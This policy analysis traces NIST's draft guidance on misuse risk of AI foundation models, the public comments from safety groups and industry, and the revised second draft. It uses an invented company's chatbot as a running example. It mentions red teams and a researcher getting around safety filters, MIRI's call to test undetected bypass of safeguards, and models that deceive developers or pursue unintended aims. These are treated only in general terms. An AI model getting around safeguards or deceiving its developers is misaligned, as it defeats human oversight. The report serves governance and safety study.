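After the red team succeeds, Larkfield adds a filter that reads whole conversations instead of single messages. A second team gets 300 hours and fails. Larkfield releases Lark 3 as a hosted chatbot and postpones fine-tuning. It decides against publishing the weights, because anyone who downloaded them could run the model without the filters, and the trial with volunteers suggested that the unprotected model was over the limit.

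### Objective 6: watch what happens after release

The U.S. AI Safety Institute listed five practices for the period after release:

- monitor the places where people use the model, while protecting their privacy;
- prepare a process for responding to misuse, and consider practicing it in drills;
- protect and reward employees who report problems;
- offer a safe harbor to outside researchers;
- pay bounties to people who find weaknesses and report them properly.

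The documentation mostly consists of summaries of these arrangements, along with the terms of the bounties.

The safe harbor matters most to safety researchers outside the companies. Under it, a company promises not to sue researchers or restrict their accounts if they test a model in good faith and follow the company's disclosure policy. AISI also suggested giving vetted researchers access to model versions with fewer safeguards.

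Three weeks after Lark 3's release, a researcher finds a way around the new filter and reports it under Larkfield's safe harbor policy. Larkfield fixes the problem, pays a bounty and hires the red team again, because the team's earlier failure to break the safeguards is no longer evidence that they work.

### Objective 7: tell others

NIST asked developers to publish regular transparency reports covering their test methods and results, safeguards, relevant facts about the training data, and how they make release decisions. Developers could withhold details that would endanger the public or help people defeat the safeguards.

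AISI also recommended that developers regularly give information to people who are independent of the project and free to criticize it, for instance by making its failings public, and that they send verified reports of misuse to AI incident databases. The documentation lists who receives the information and describes how the developer reports incidents.

Larkfield publishes its limit, the design of its trial and the results, but not the details of its filters. It gives a university group the full record and permission to publish criticism. A reader of the public report can now object that a limit of two times is too lax, or that 60 volunteers are too few.

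### Leaving the threshold to the developer

AISI had good reasons not to set a threshold itself. The draft builds on the AI RMF, which already lets each organization decide how much risk to accept. The science was also too weak to support a number. AISI listed seven problems in measuring misuse risk, including that the link between a measured capability and actual harm is often unclear. An attacker may also need equipment, materials and a way to distribute a weapon, and testing a chatbot provides little information about these.

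The drawback is that the draft's tests are only as strict as the company applying them. The competitor with a limit of five times could run the same trial as Larkfield, get the same result and release its model with no biology filters. It would satisfy the central test of Objective 5 because the risk would be within its own tolerance. AISI's request for "proportionate" safeguards would count against the release, but the competitor would also decide what was proportionate.

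Transparency is the draft's main answer to this problem. In the CSIS interview, host Gregory Allen suggested that a bank's chief technology officer could ask an AI supplier to show that it followed the guidance. Kelly agreed and noted that the US government was also a potential buyer. Pressure from customers would work best for risks they care about. A bank has an obvious commercial reason to ask whether a chatbot helps criminals attack its computers, but less reason to ask about biological weapons.

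The draft may also have been linked to a legal duty. In the executive order, President Biden told the Commerce Department to make developers of potential dual-use models report the results of red-team tests "based on guidance developed by NIST". Until the department set its own criteria, this requirement would apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers would have had to report their results, but they would not have had to achieve any particular result. The reporting rules were still unfinished at the time of the interview, and President Trump revoked the order the following January.

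### An open comment round

Anyone could comment on the draft, and AISI invited views on all of it, including objectives or practices to add or delete. In NIST's *Request for Comments on the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's Draft Document* (2024), it also asked five optional questions:

1. What makes the objectives hard to meet in practice?
2. How could the guidance better reflect differences between forms of release, and between text, images and audio?
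3. How could it give real-world monitoring its proper role in risk assessment?
4. How could documentation be useful without exposing confidential information?
5. How could developers and their partners work together better?

Most of these questions are about how to make the existing approach work. AISI did not ask whether developers should set their own thresholds or whether the guidance should also cover accidents, though commenters could raise both issues.

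AISI refused confidential comments. This kept the process open, but it was a problem for a biosecurity researcher whose best evidence was too sensitive to publish. Consortium members had an alternative. The law behind their agreement with NIST protects confidential business information, and Kelly said the consortium had just launched task forces on biosecurity and safeguards.

AISI staff already knew some safety researchers' published work when they asked for comments on the draft. In its notes, AISI cited several GovAI publications, METR's work on how much developers can improve a model after training, and an IAPS paper on responding to incidents. IAPS wasn't on the consortium's launch list. The citations don't prove that any of these papers changed the text.

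Kelly expected to finish the guidance by the end of 2024. In January 2025, AISI instead issued a second draft for comment, which it announced in NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*.

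## What safety researchers and others asked NIST to change

Safety groups had been writing to NIST about AI guidance for months before AISI released its misuse draft. In December 2023, NIST (2023) requested information on its tasks under Executive Order 14110, including how to apply the AI RMF to generative AI. At least three safety groups answered:

- GovAI's *Response to the RFI Related to NIST's Assignments Under the Executive Order* recommended that developers publish safety policies, model the most severe threats and run evaluations throughout development.
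- IAPS's *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems* argued that outside auditors and red teams need enough access, independence, expertise and resources to do the job.
- Apollo Research offered definitions of auditing, evaluation, benchmarking and red-teaming, and described how it tests models at different stages of their life.

GovAI, METR and Apollo Research then commented on the draft of the generative AI companion, NIST AI 600-1. NIST (2024) had set a June 2 deadline for comments. NIST's list of commenters also includes Amazon, the American Bankers Association and three music industry bodies.

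The companion covered many kinds of risk, most of them outside these groups' specialty. The misuse draft was much closer to their own work, and they could reuse arguments they had already made. For instance, GovAI's recommendation about safety policies reappeared in September as a request for "safety frameworks".

### The September 2024 comments

Five GovAI researchers, Schuett, Williams and colleagues (2024), filed a long submission on the misuse draft in their own names, with replacement sentences for AISI to use. MIRI (2024) sent a five-page letter. IAPS, METR, the Center for AI Policy (an advocacy group) and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which works on pandemics and biological weapons, also commented.

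GovAI could argue its case inside the consortium as well as in writing, because Schuett belonged to Task Force 5.1, part of its fifth working group. The trade association SIIA (2024) urged AISI to work closely with that task force before finalizing the guidance. MIRI and IAPS were not members of the consortium.

### What the safety groups requested

#### Which models to cover

The GovAI researchers worried that developers would not know whether the guidance was meant for them. They estimated that developers had already released at least 180 models that met the draft's conditions on size and self-supervised training, and they thought few, if any, posed serious risks. They wanted AISI to give examples of models the guidance would probably cover, such as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and of models it probably would not, such as one that only handles images. Under their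 proposal, developers of models above 10^26 operations would follow more extensive practices, and other developers could use a lighter version.

Their proposed wording mistakenly described the most capable models as those trained with "less than" 10^26 operations, the reverse of what they argued everywhere else. If NIST had adopted that sentence unchanged, it would have placed the heaviest demands on the smallest models.

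*NIST AI 800-1, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, by the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, mainly asked AISI to name biological AI models explicitly. The center argued that some had grown large and general enough to meet the executive order's definition of a dual-use foundation model. Its chief example was ESM3, a protein-design model trained on data from 2.78 billion proteins, whose largest version has 98 billion parameters. The GovAI researchers were less sure that such tools fit the definition, and suggested that AISI say parts of the guidance might apply to them anyway.

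The center also thought AISI's advice on red-teaming could be dangerous when applied to these models. Red teams usually test whether a chatbot will give novices information that experts already have. A biological model might instead design a virus that nobody has seen before, and the only way to be certain the design works is to make the virus. The center asked AISI to recommend harmless stand-in experiments, stronger cybersecurity for red-teaming, and a policy on which results to publish. It also said that laboratories checking a model's output should follow the White House rules on dangerous pathogen research.

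Developers cannot test for every biological accident or crime, so the center wanted them to begin with two pandemic-level dangers. A model could make it much easier to bring back viruses that are extinct or exist only in laboratories, or to create new pathogens that could start a pandemic. The center also wanted developers to consider what someone could do by combining their model with other biological tools.

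#### What to show before release

The GovAI researchers wanted AISI to recommend safety frameworks and safety cases for the most capable models. A *safety framework* is a company's policy for keeping its models' risks acceptable. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs, and another 13 developers had signaled that they would publish one by February 2025. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. The nuclear and aviation industries already use safety cases.

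AISI had asked for most of the parts of a safety case, including threat profiles, test results and reasons for releasing a model. Under the GovAI proposal, a developer would have to combine them into one argument and say what would invalidate it. Larkfield, the invented company with the chatbot model Lark 3, would argue that its filters stop novices from getting dangerous help. It would cite the red team that failed after 300 hours and state that the argument no longer holds once someone finds a way around the filters.

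MIRI was more doubtful about the evidence itself. It thought that tests of AI capabilities were often too uncertain to guide decisions, and that developers might take false comfort from them. It asked AISI to say so plainly and to add several recommendations:

- describe "red lines", meaning firm commitments to halt development or limit deployment if specific tests show certain capabilities;
- define how to check that safeguards are adequate, for example by testing whether someone can get past them without being noticed;
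- keep a track record of capability predictions and how accurate they were;
- where necessary, release powerful models only in ways that the developer can reverse;
- prepare a procedure for quickly withdrawing a model that turns out to be unacceptably dangerous.

MIRI wanted to make keeping a track record of forecasts a separate practice under Objective 4. This was a smaller change than it looks, because AISI had already recommended documenting forecasts alongside later measurements.

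Several commenters thought developers might underestimate their models' capabilities by testing them badly. METR asked for more guidance on robust safeguards and on *capability elicitation*, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. In its response to AISI's request for comments, IAPS proposed measuring a model both alone and with the tools and supporting software that an attacker might add. Stanford scholars (Stanford HAI, 2024) wanted developers to treat test results as a lower bound on what a model can do. They cited a study in which changing only the prompt format shifted a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points.

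#### When to act, and what to do after release

IAPS proposed reordering the seven objectives to follow a model's life cycle, from assessment before training to analysis after an incident, so that a developer halfway through training could find the relevant advice in one place. The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Comment on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) suggested a smaller change to address the same problem, adding a roadmap that would specify when to carry out each practice.

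IAPS also wanted NIST to split Objective 6 in two, one for collecting information about misuse and one for responding to it. It asked for more detail on preventing theft, more uses for red teams before release, and more guidance on transparency.

The GovAI researchers focused on AI agents, systems that pursue complex goals with little human instruction. An agent's text output might look harmless even when its actions are not, so they suggested also monitoring its effects on its surroundings. They also suggested giving agents a way to identify themselves to the people and software they deal with. Their other requests included reporting near misses, separating safety incidents from security incidents, and telling the government about a model's estimated risks before its release.

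### What industry and civil liberties groups requested

SIIA asked AISI to provide technical guidance for every practice and to label a practice "aspirational" where no such guidance existed. Policymakers had begun to write NIST guidance into statutes, as in Colorado, and SIIA worried that a suggestion could become a legal duty that nobody knew how to perform. This concern is reasonable, but the label would also give companies an excuse to skip useful practices that nobody had standardized yet.

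The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) complained that AISI had put unrealistic responsibilities on model developers and left out the companies that adapt and deploy their models. It also questioned how the draft met the executive order's call for red-teaming guidelines, because it found no specific instructions for conducting a red-team test.

The Frontier Model Forum (2024), which represents leading developers, was friendlier. Among other requests, it asked NIST to distinguish clearly between a *model* and a *system*, meaning the model plus any filters and other software around it. Testing both would show how much the safeguards contribute.

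The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) asked AISI to separate predictable risks from those that depend on context, address networks of AI systems through which misuse can spread, include a way to report incidents, and tailor the guidance to open and closed models. It is hard to tell from a later text whether AISI acted on the request about incidents, because AISI had already recommended reporting misuse to incident databases.

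Two consortium members, the Center for Democracy & Technology and the research institute Data & Society, argued in joint comments that AISI relied too heavily on technical experts (CDT and Data & Society, 2024). They wanted developers to consult social scientists, advocacy groups and people likely to be harmed by misuse, from planning through to monitoring. They also wanted developers to warn business customers that safeguards are fragile, because fine-tuning even on harmless data can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. The privacy group EPIC (2024) filed separate comments.

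### Numbers or the developer's judgment

AISI had let each developer decide how much risk was too much. MIRI objected that developers should not set these limits alone. MIRI said independent experts and the public should at least be able to criticize the limits, and ideally qualified third parties would set or approve them.

MIRI also wanted the limits to be numerical. In its example, a developer promises not to deploy a model in a way that has more than a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing more than 1,000 people. Such limits could draw on those in other high-stakes industries and would give the field a minimum standard. The example limits each deployment separately, so if companies made ten independent deployments, each exactly at the limit, the chance of at least one such disaster would be about 1%.

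It is hard to tell whether a model is over the limit. Larkfield can't release Lark 3 thousands of times to see how often it causes a disaster, and MIRI acknowledged that there were no good methods for estimating such probabilities. So for the most severe risks, MIRI asked for a safety case that an independent party had assessed.

The GovAI researchers instead argued that because risk estimates were unreliable, developers should not use them to decide whether to release a model. They preferred *capability thresholds*, which tie a measured ability to the safeguards it requires. For example, Larkfield might decide in advance that any model scoring at least 60% on its troubleshooting test, the experts' average, needs working filters before release. Lark 3 scored 70%, so it would need the filters, and no one would have to estimate a death toll to apply the rule. Risk estimates would still help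 Larkfield choose the 60% threshold.

Industry objected on grounds of feasibility. SIIA called the developer's own risk tolerance a subjective benchmark and predicted that people would expect companies to eliminate any possibility of harm. AISI's draft gives little support for that prediction, because it explicitly lets companies tolerate some risk. CDT and Data & Society would have let developers decide how much risk to tolerate, but with clearer guidance and more openness about how they decided.

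MIRI's request for outside review is stronger than its request for numbers. A company that wants to release a model can usually find assumptions that bring a rough probability under the limit, and MIRI warned about such "unprincipled arguments". An outside reviewer can challenge the assumptions whether or not the limit is a number. Capability thresholds are easier to check, but they also need outside review because a company can set them too high.

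### Absolute or marginal risk

Many commenters wanted AISI to judge a model by its *marginal risk*. A group of researchers at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (Princeton CITP, 2024) defined this as the risk a release adds beyond that of existing models and other technology. Four days after AISI published its draft, another Commerce Department agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), recommended this approach for models with openly available weights. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wanted the two agencies to be consistent.

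The basic argument is persuasive, because making a chatbot withhold dangerous information does little for public safety if a search engine already provides it. AISI had accepted part of the argument, since it told developers to compare a model's help with what an attacker could get elsewhere. The Frontier Model Forum asked AISI to say whether this comparison meant marginal risk.

The result depends heavily on what the model is compared with, however. In Larkfield's trial, nine of 30 novices succeeded with an unprotected Lark 3, compared with four of 30 who had only the internet. Suppose a rival has already published a model with which nine of 30 novices also succeed. Compared with that model, Lark 3 adds almost nothing, though it is just as capable as before. If every company compares its model with the latest release, a series of small increases in danger can add up to a large one. Princeton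 CITP recommended updating the assessments as more capable open models appear, which keeps them accurate but also raises the baseline.

Commenters also disagreed about what to do when nobody has measured the marginal risk. Stanford HAI wanted AISI to affirm that its guidance should not discourage open release "absent evidence of marginal risk". Under that wording, a lack of research would favor release, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security pointed out that there were no public studies of the misuse risk from biological models such as ESM3. MIRI said that great uncertainty about a powerful model may itself be a reason not to release it widely.

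The Frontier Model Forum favored measuring marginal risk for weapons and other major threats to public safety, but thought absolute risk might suit harms such as bias, where it matters whether a system is biased at all.

### Openly released weights

Publishing a model's weights lets outsiders study it, improve it and run it without sending their data to its developer. It also lets them remove the safeguards, and the developer can't take the weights back. The GovAI researchers described both the benefits and the risks, and asked AISI for stricter advice. They wanted developers to consider alternatives to publishing weights, to do more extensive risk assessments before publishing those of a highly capable model, and not to publish the weights of any model more capable than all existing ones. MIRI also preferred that developers host powerful models themselves, because a developer can restrict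 or withdraw a model it hosts.

Jung (2024), a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, gave the fullest defense of open models in *Comments of TechFreedom*, calling the guidance "inherently hostile" to them. Some recommended safeguards, such as limiting who can use a model or returning to an earlier version, are impossible once anyone can download the model. Jung proposed separate guidance for open and closed models, or at least labels showing which practices applied to each.

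Jung was right that AISI wrote much of its advice with hosted models in mind, but some of the criticism was overstated. Jung wrote that AISI mentioned weighing benefits only in a footnote on the last page, but AISI also told developers to weigh benefits when setting their risk thresholds. Advice on preventing theft is also useful to open developers, who need to protect a model's weights while they decide whether to publish them.

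Jung also thought AISI's draft could not be reconciled with NTIA's report. NTIA had found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions on open models were warranted or that they never would be. But that finding is about open models in general, so a developer can accept it and still decide, as AISI advised, that a particular model is too dangerous to publish.

Other commenters sought a compromise. SIIA pointed out that there are many degrees of openness between a closed model and one that anyone can download and modify. CDT and Data & Society noted that Google and Meta had published safety tools and instructions alongside their open models, and asked AISI to add this practice to its list of example safeguards. Such tools would help a business that wants to use an open model responsibly, but they would not stop an attacker who chooses not to install them.

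### Outside evaluators and public records

Stanford HAI wanted AISI to support both outsiders' ability to repeat a company's test and their freedom to run a different one. Repeating the test can catch mistakes in it, but the company has still chosen the questions.

Developers would report details such as the prompts, the model's settings and how they collected the data, so that others could repeat their tests. Stanford cited a May 2024 index that found only three of 14 major developers ran tests for intentional harm that outsiders could reproduce. AISI would protect independent testing by spelling out what a legal safe harbor should contain. Researchers would know what counts as good faith and when to give advance notice, and they could appeal if a company decided they had broken its rules.

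Industry groups were more worried about disclosure than about outside testing. The Frontier Model Forum warned that published test details could help attackers or end up in the training data of later models, which might then do well just because they had seen the questions. It suggested publishing only some of the prompts. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wanted AISI to clarify that it was not asking for public documents, and SIIA feared that companies might delay or withhold models because disclosure exposed them to lawsuits.

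MIRI wanted documents to be public by default, but it would let a developer restrict information that was dangerous to share. Its position was therefore fairly close to the Forum's and further from the Chamber's, since a company would need a safety reason to keep a document private. The Forum's split set of prompts would let outsiders check part of a test without spoiling all of it, though the company would choose which part. An evaluator with confidential access could check the rest.

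Commenters also differed over who counts as an expert. For biological threats, the Forum recommended microbiologists, virologists and others with laboratory experience. CDT and Data & Society also wanted subject experts on red teams, but warned that a team chosen too narrowly, such as one made up of specialists in sophisticated cyberattacks, might forget to test whether a model can write a convincing phishing email. The two groups said red teams should also include people who study the social side of an attack, and should know the common tricks for getting around safeguards.

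### Misuse only, or loss of control too

The safety groups accepted that AISI had limited this draft to deliberate misuse. MIRI asked for later guidance on accidents and on misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. It added that malicious users may also be careless, and could raise both risks by running powerful models without proper precautions. The Center for AI Policy called misalignment an "equally important" concern and suggested covering it in either similar guidelines or an expanded draft.

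The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security was concerned that a developer under pressure to prove that its red team had found something dangerous might commission a risky experiment, which could lead to a laboratory accident. The center asked AISI either to cover accidental misuse or to state in the title that the guidance was only about deliberate misuse and write another document on accidents. It noted that the executive order did not limit NIST to deliberate misuse. Stanford HAI also encouraged guidance on other risks, but read the order as focused on misuse.

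There was a good case for a separate document on misalignment. AISI had built its draft around attackers, and studying attackers reveals little about what a model might do on its own initiative. MIRI also feared that weak arguments for meeting a misuse threshold could become the de facto standard for misaligned AI, where they would be even less valid. Adding the word "misalignment" to the existing practices could have encouraged this.

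The drawback was that nothing obliged NIST to write the second document. Until it did, a company could follow all of AISI's advice without testing whether its model would deceive its developers.

CDT and Data & Society wanted the draft to also cover bias, discrimination and hallucination. They argued that people can deliberately misuse a model to discriminate, and that the harms AISI did cover often fall on particular groups. Sexual deepfakes mostly target women, for example, and some automated filters disproportionately remove images of LGBTQ+ people. A safeguard designed without considering bias could therefore fail the people it is meant to protect. They argued for changing the draft at once, while MIRI was content to wait for a later one.

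### Requests from several camps

Groups that otherwise disagreed sometimes made the same request, often for different reasons. MIRI and SIIA both wanted AISI to separate what developers could already do from what they could only hope to do. MIRI didn't want anyone to mistake a weak test for proof of safety, and SIIA didn't want companies to be required to do the impossible.

| Request | Made by | Main difference |
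|---|---|---|
| Be franker about the limits of current methods | MIRI, SIIA | MIRI wanted more caution about releases, and SIIA wanted more realistic demands on companies |
| Say more about companies that adapt or deploy models | GovAI researchers, Stanford HAI, SIIA, U.S. Chamber of Commerce | The GovAI researchers also wanted more from the original developers, while the trade groups thought AISI already expected too much of them |
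| Address AI agents | GovAI researchers, Princeton CITP, Center for Data Innovation | The GovAI researchers stressed monitoring, Princeton stressed testing for attacks, and the Center for Data Innovation stressed networks of systems |
| Treat open models differently | GovAI researchers, Jung, SIIA, Center for Data Innovation | The GovAI researchers wanted stricter advice for highly capable models, and Jung wanted AISI to give the benefits of openness more weight |
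| Clarify who should see the documentation | MIRI, Center for AI Policy, U.S. Chamber of Commerce | MIRI favored publication by default, and the Chamber opposed making the documents public |

The request about agents was probably the easiest for AISI to grant, because the commenters' proposals were compatible. Any change to the guidance on open models that satisfied Jung was likely to disappoint the GovAI researchers. Only the safety groups seem to have supported safety cases, red lines and a procedure for withdrawing dangerous models.

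## The second draft and its fate: which comments left a trace

AISI released its second draft of NIST AI 800-1 on January 15, 2025, five days before President Trump took office. More than 70 experts from industry, academia and civil society had commented on the first draft, according to NIST's announcement, which listed five main changes:

- a new appendix on ways to measure misuse risk;
- two long appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on cyber misuse;
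- more emphasis on marginal risk;
- changes to make the guidance more useful to developers of open models;
- advice for other companies and groups in the AI supply chain.

All five changes that NIST listed are in the text. The U.S. AI Safety Institute (AISI) kept the seven objectives, but the document grew from 19 pages to 58, not counting references, with almost all the growth in the appendices. NIST did not list another set of changes, in which AISI removed or softened several of its firmest recommendations, including some that safety researchers had asked it to strengthen.

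### The seven objectives, old and new

**Objective 1 (identify risks).** Under the first draft, developers would list possible attackers and then predict what the model could do. AISI reversed the order, so developers now start with evidence from similar models already in use. Each threat profile breaks an attack into a chain of tasks and shows where the model would help.

AISI also changed the records it asked developers to keep. It had asked for capability forecasts alongside later measurements, and now asked them to compare past risk assessments with the actual impact of existing models, "when and if relevant and accessible". Actual impact matters more than test scores, but that qualification makes the comparison easy to skip.

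**Objective 2 (plan)** changed the most. The U.S. AI Safety Institute had originally told developers to set and document a risk threshold for each threat profile. In the second draft, it instead told them to choose safeguards that suit the capabilities they expect and explain why those safeguards are adequate. Developers still consider their own "risk tolerances", but they don't have to set a threshold for each threat.

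Larkfield, the invented company, would write down that a model with expert-level troubleshooting skills needs biology filters. It would no longer have to state its limit of two times, nor would its competitor have to state its limit of five. Outsiders might never see a number, so they would find it harder to object that a company tolerates too much risk.

**Objective 3 (prevent theft).** AISI replaced "theft" with "unauthorized access". It also added "if necessary" to the objective's title, since a developer that plans to publish a model's weights has less reason to guard them. It kept the advice to halt development if the risk of theft is too high, but removed the comparison with the developer's threshold.

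The second draft made the testing advice under Objective 4 (measure) more specific. AISI advised developers to test a model during training, after training and inside a finished product, and to try to get its best performance through better prompts, extra software and fine-tuning. It also suggested testing with and without safeguards, which partly addresses the Frontier Model Forum's request to distinguish a model from the system around it.

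The advice on red teams became weaker. In the first draft, developers had to verify that a well-resourced red team could not misuse the model before claiming that an attacker was unlikely to succeed. In the second, AISI advised them to evaluate whether such a team could misuse the model, and no longer tied the result to any claim about safety. AISI had also told developers in the first draft to rely on outside experts who were "meaningfully independent", but in the second it listed independence as one of several factors to consider when choosing a team.

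**Objective 5 (decide on release).** In the second draft, AISI replaced the practice to "only pursue deployments where misuse risk is adequately managed" with one to adopt "appropriate deployment strategies". A developer that can't manage the risk should now consider changing or delaying the release, while the first draft had also mentioned canceling it. Similarly, the last resort in the list of safeguards changed from not developing the model to delaying its development.

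**Objective 6 (monitor).** AISI kept all five practices and expanded the one on reporting problems, which had covered employees and contractors, to include the public. The Center for Data Innovation had asked for a way to report incidents after release. But AISI dropped restricting access as an example of how to respond to misuse. It still listed withdrawing a model as an option, but raised the threshold from "significant" to "sufficiently extreme" risk. MIRI had instead wanted a procedure for withdrawing dangerous models quickly.

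**Objective 7 (disclose).** AISI now recommended that transparency reports include tests done after release and plans for improving safety, and suggested aligning the reports with international commitments that companies had already made. It dropped its advice to share information with independent people who are free to criticize the developer, and instead recommended sharing it with other companies and groups in the supply chain, "as appropriate". Larkfield could still give a university group its full record and let the group publish criticism, but AISI no longer recommended this.

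Many of these cuts suit industry. SIIA had complained that a developer's own risk tolerance was a subjective benchmark, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce had opposed making documents public. AISI didn't explain the cuts. It may have agreed with the two groups, or thought more developers would follow less demanding guidance.

### Marginal risk

AISI now applied the whole document, and not just the impact assessments, to "the additional or novel misuse risk that a model introduces".

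In the cyber appendix's worked example, a model automates a task that takes 20% of an attacker's time. The attacker can then carry out an attack in 80% of the time it used to take, and so can attempt 1.25 times as many attacks (1 ÷ 0.8). If the harm from this type of attack grows in proportion, the marginal risk is 25% of the current harm. For a type of crime that costs victims $1 billion a year, that would be $250 million a year.

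AISI warned that the estimate could be too high if the extra targets are harder to break into, or too low if cheaper attacks attract more criminals. For rare disasters, AISI suggested multiplying the harm by the increase in its probability.

Choosing a baseline is the hard part, and the calculation that follows is easy. AISI counted existing models among the tools that attackers already have. It also told developers to update their assessments as the world changes, but it didn't offer a way to deal with a baseline that rises each time a model is released.

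### The new appendices

#### How to read a test

The appendix on measurement sorts tests by their setting, who or what grades them, how much of the work the model does alone, and how closely the task resembles real misuse. That resemblance determines what a developer can conclude from a test. The most direct evidence comes from a task almost identical to the misuse, or from a safe substitute that requires the same skills.

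As in the first draft, a much easier task is useful mainly when the model fails it. If a model can't find obvious flaws in a few lines of code, it probably can't break into a well-defended network.

#### Chemical and biological misuse

AISI divided this work between developers, who know what their models can do, and government agencies, which know more about who might attempt an attack and how. The appendix describes three types of attacker outside governments: an organized violent group, a scientist with advanced training, and a lone actor or small group with little expertise. Developers then ask which barriers a model would lower for each. Some are technical, such as not knowing why an experiment failed. Others are operational, such as lacking equipment, or motivational, such as believing the task is impossible.

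The appendix also sorts capabilities by how useful they are for legitimate work. AISI suggested that a company might require a basic identity check before helping someone review scientific literature, and proof of a research affiliation as well before giving detailed laboratory assistance. The company would tightly restrict help with spreading a dangerous agent, which has few legitimate uses.

AISI gave detailed advice on *uplift studies*, which compare how well people do a task with and without a model. It wanted them to be large enough to rule out a worrying effect, and asked developers to publish their sample size calculations. Larkfield's trial, with 30 volunteers in each group, would look weak by this standard. In its internet-only group, 13% succeeded. Larkfield would need about 140 volunteers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate at the usual 5% significance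 level.

The second draft contains much of what the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had requested, including harmless stand-in experiments, caution about publishing results, and compliance with the federal policy on dangerous pathogen research. But the center's main request was for AISI to cover biological AI models explicitly. AISI called them an important possible source of risk but left methods for testing them out of the appendix. NIST had separately asked for public input on the safety of such models in October 2024.

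Although the document focuses on deliberate misuse, AISI also wrote in the appendix that developers may consider unintentional harm by researchers who lack safety expertise or oversight. This is a small step towards the guidance on accidents that MIRI and the Johns Hopkins center wanted. The document still includes no practice for a model that pursues its own aims.

#### Cyber misuse

AISI described three ways in which a model could increase the harm from cyberattacks. Attackers could attempt more of them, attackers could succeed more often, and people who previously lacked the skills could start carrying them out. AISI recommended giving a model the same tools a human expert would use, such as a debugger, and improving the setup on practice tasks before running the real test.

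The hardest problem is telling attackers from defenders, because a request for a model to find a flaw in a program can look the same whether the person wants to fix the flaw or exploit it. AISI therefore suggested releasing a model with strong hacking skills to trusted defenders first, so that they can fix some flaws before attackers get access. It acknowledged that many organizations are slow to install fixes and that some old systems can't receive them.

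### Open models and the supply chain

Besides adding "if necessary" to the guidance on theft, AISI made several changes for open developers. It suggested that they set up a way to hear about misuse and work with the websites that host their models. It also suggested that, before publishing a model's weights, they offer the model through a service they control to see what happens.

Neither side of the argument about openness got everything it wanted. AISI did not provide the separate guidance or the labels that Jung had proposed, and it did not adopt the limit that the GovAI researchers wanted on publishing the weights of the most capable models.

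The GovAI researchers had also asked for heavier duties on developers of the most capable models. AISI instead wrote that the practices may vary with the "size and resources of the developer". This eases the burden on small companies, but a small company can build or modify a dangerous model.

A new section gives suggestions to eight groups outside the original developer, from cloud companies to the public. Cloud companies can help protect model weights, for example, and app stores can ban harmful uses in their terms of service. Businesses that adapt a model should start from the original developer's risk information and examine how their own changes affect the risk. Most of the suggestions are short and refer back to the seven objectives.

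### What happened to nine requests

The table follows nine requests from the first comment round into the second draft.

| Request | Made by | In the second draft? | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advise companies other than the original developer | GovAI researchers, Stanford HAI, SIIA, U.S. Chamber of Commerce | Yes | Section 3 |
| Say more about getting a model's best performance in tests | METR, IAPS | Yes | Practice 4.1, Appendix E |
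| Judge models by marginal risk | Princeton CITP, U.S. Chamber of Commerce | Yes | Section 2, Practice 1.3 |
| Be franker about the limits of current methods | MIRI, SIIA | Partly: AISI said some objectives may be out of reach, but did not label individual practices | Sections 4 and 5 |
| Show when in a model's life cycle each step belongs | IAPS, Center for AI Policy | Partly: AISI added a diagram but did not reorder the objectives | Section 5 |
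| Use capability thresholds | GovAI researchers | Partly: developers match capabilities to safeguards, but don't set thresholds | Practice 2.1 |
| Cover biological AI models | Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | Mostly no: AISI mentioned them but left out how to test them | Appendix D |
| Recommend safety cases | GovAI researchers, MIRI | No, though developers should explain why their safeguards are adequate | Practice 2.1 comes closest |
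| Set numerical risk limits, with outside review | MIRI | No: AISI removed risk thresholds altogether | None |

AISI fully adopted some requests about how to measure risk and who should help manage it. Requests that would have restricted a developer's freedom to release a model were much less successful. AISI also left out MIRI's red lines and several smaller GovAI proposals, such as reporting near misses and giving AI agents a way to identify themselves.

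AISI also did not adopt MIRI's request to make documentation public by default. It had originally described documentation as information that a developer could share with the public or selected outsiders. In the second draft, it added "internal record-keeping" as a possible purpose, so a company could write a document without sharing it.

### Why a match does not prove influence

Several groups believed their comments had influenced the second draft. The AI Alliance, an association of companies and universities that promotes open AI, wrote that NIST "adopted many of our recommendations". CDT was pleased to see several of its themes in the new text. NIST said that commenters had "meaningfully strengthened" the guidelines, but it did not say which comments led to which changes.

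These claims may all be true, but they are hard to check. At least four groups had asked for more on the supply chain, so any of them could take credit for the new section. AISI also had other reasons to make the same changes:

- **Marginal risk:** NTIA had already recommended this approach for open models.
- **Better testing:** AISI had tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 with its British counterpart in late 2024. Models did better on DNA and protein tasks when they had suitable software, and AISI cited this result in the biology appendix.
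- **More guidance on specific threats:** In October 2024, President Biden had instructed AISI in a national security memorandum to issue guidance on testing and managing the risks of these models. Consortium members were also working on chemical and biological misuse.

Copied wording would be better evidence of influence than a shared idea. The GovAI researchers make a good test case because they offered replacement text for 17 passages or sets of passages. The second draft uses none of their new sentences, but it does include one of their ideas when it recommends that developers plan for "physical security" as well as information security. This is weak evidence, since the researchers took the idea from a code of conduct that the G7 countries had published in 2023, and AISI staff could have found it there.

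The lack of copied wording doesn't show that AISI ignored the researchers. Its staff rewrote most of the document and may have accepted arguments without using their phrasing. They may also have considered safety cases carefully and rejected them.

Stronger evidence of influence would come from inside NIST. It would be fairly convincing if an internal draft from August 2024 lacked a recommendation and one from October included it with a note citing a comment. A drafter could also say publicly what changed their mind, or NIST could publish its response to each comment. Otherwise, a researcher could file a records request for the internal drafts, as Feathers did for the consortium's minutes.

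### The second round of comments

AISI took comments on the new draft until March 15, 2025. By then a new administration had taken office and revoked the executive order behind the document.

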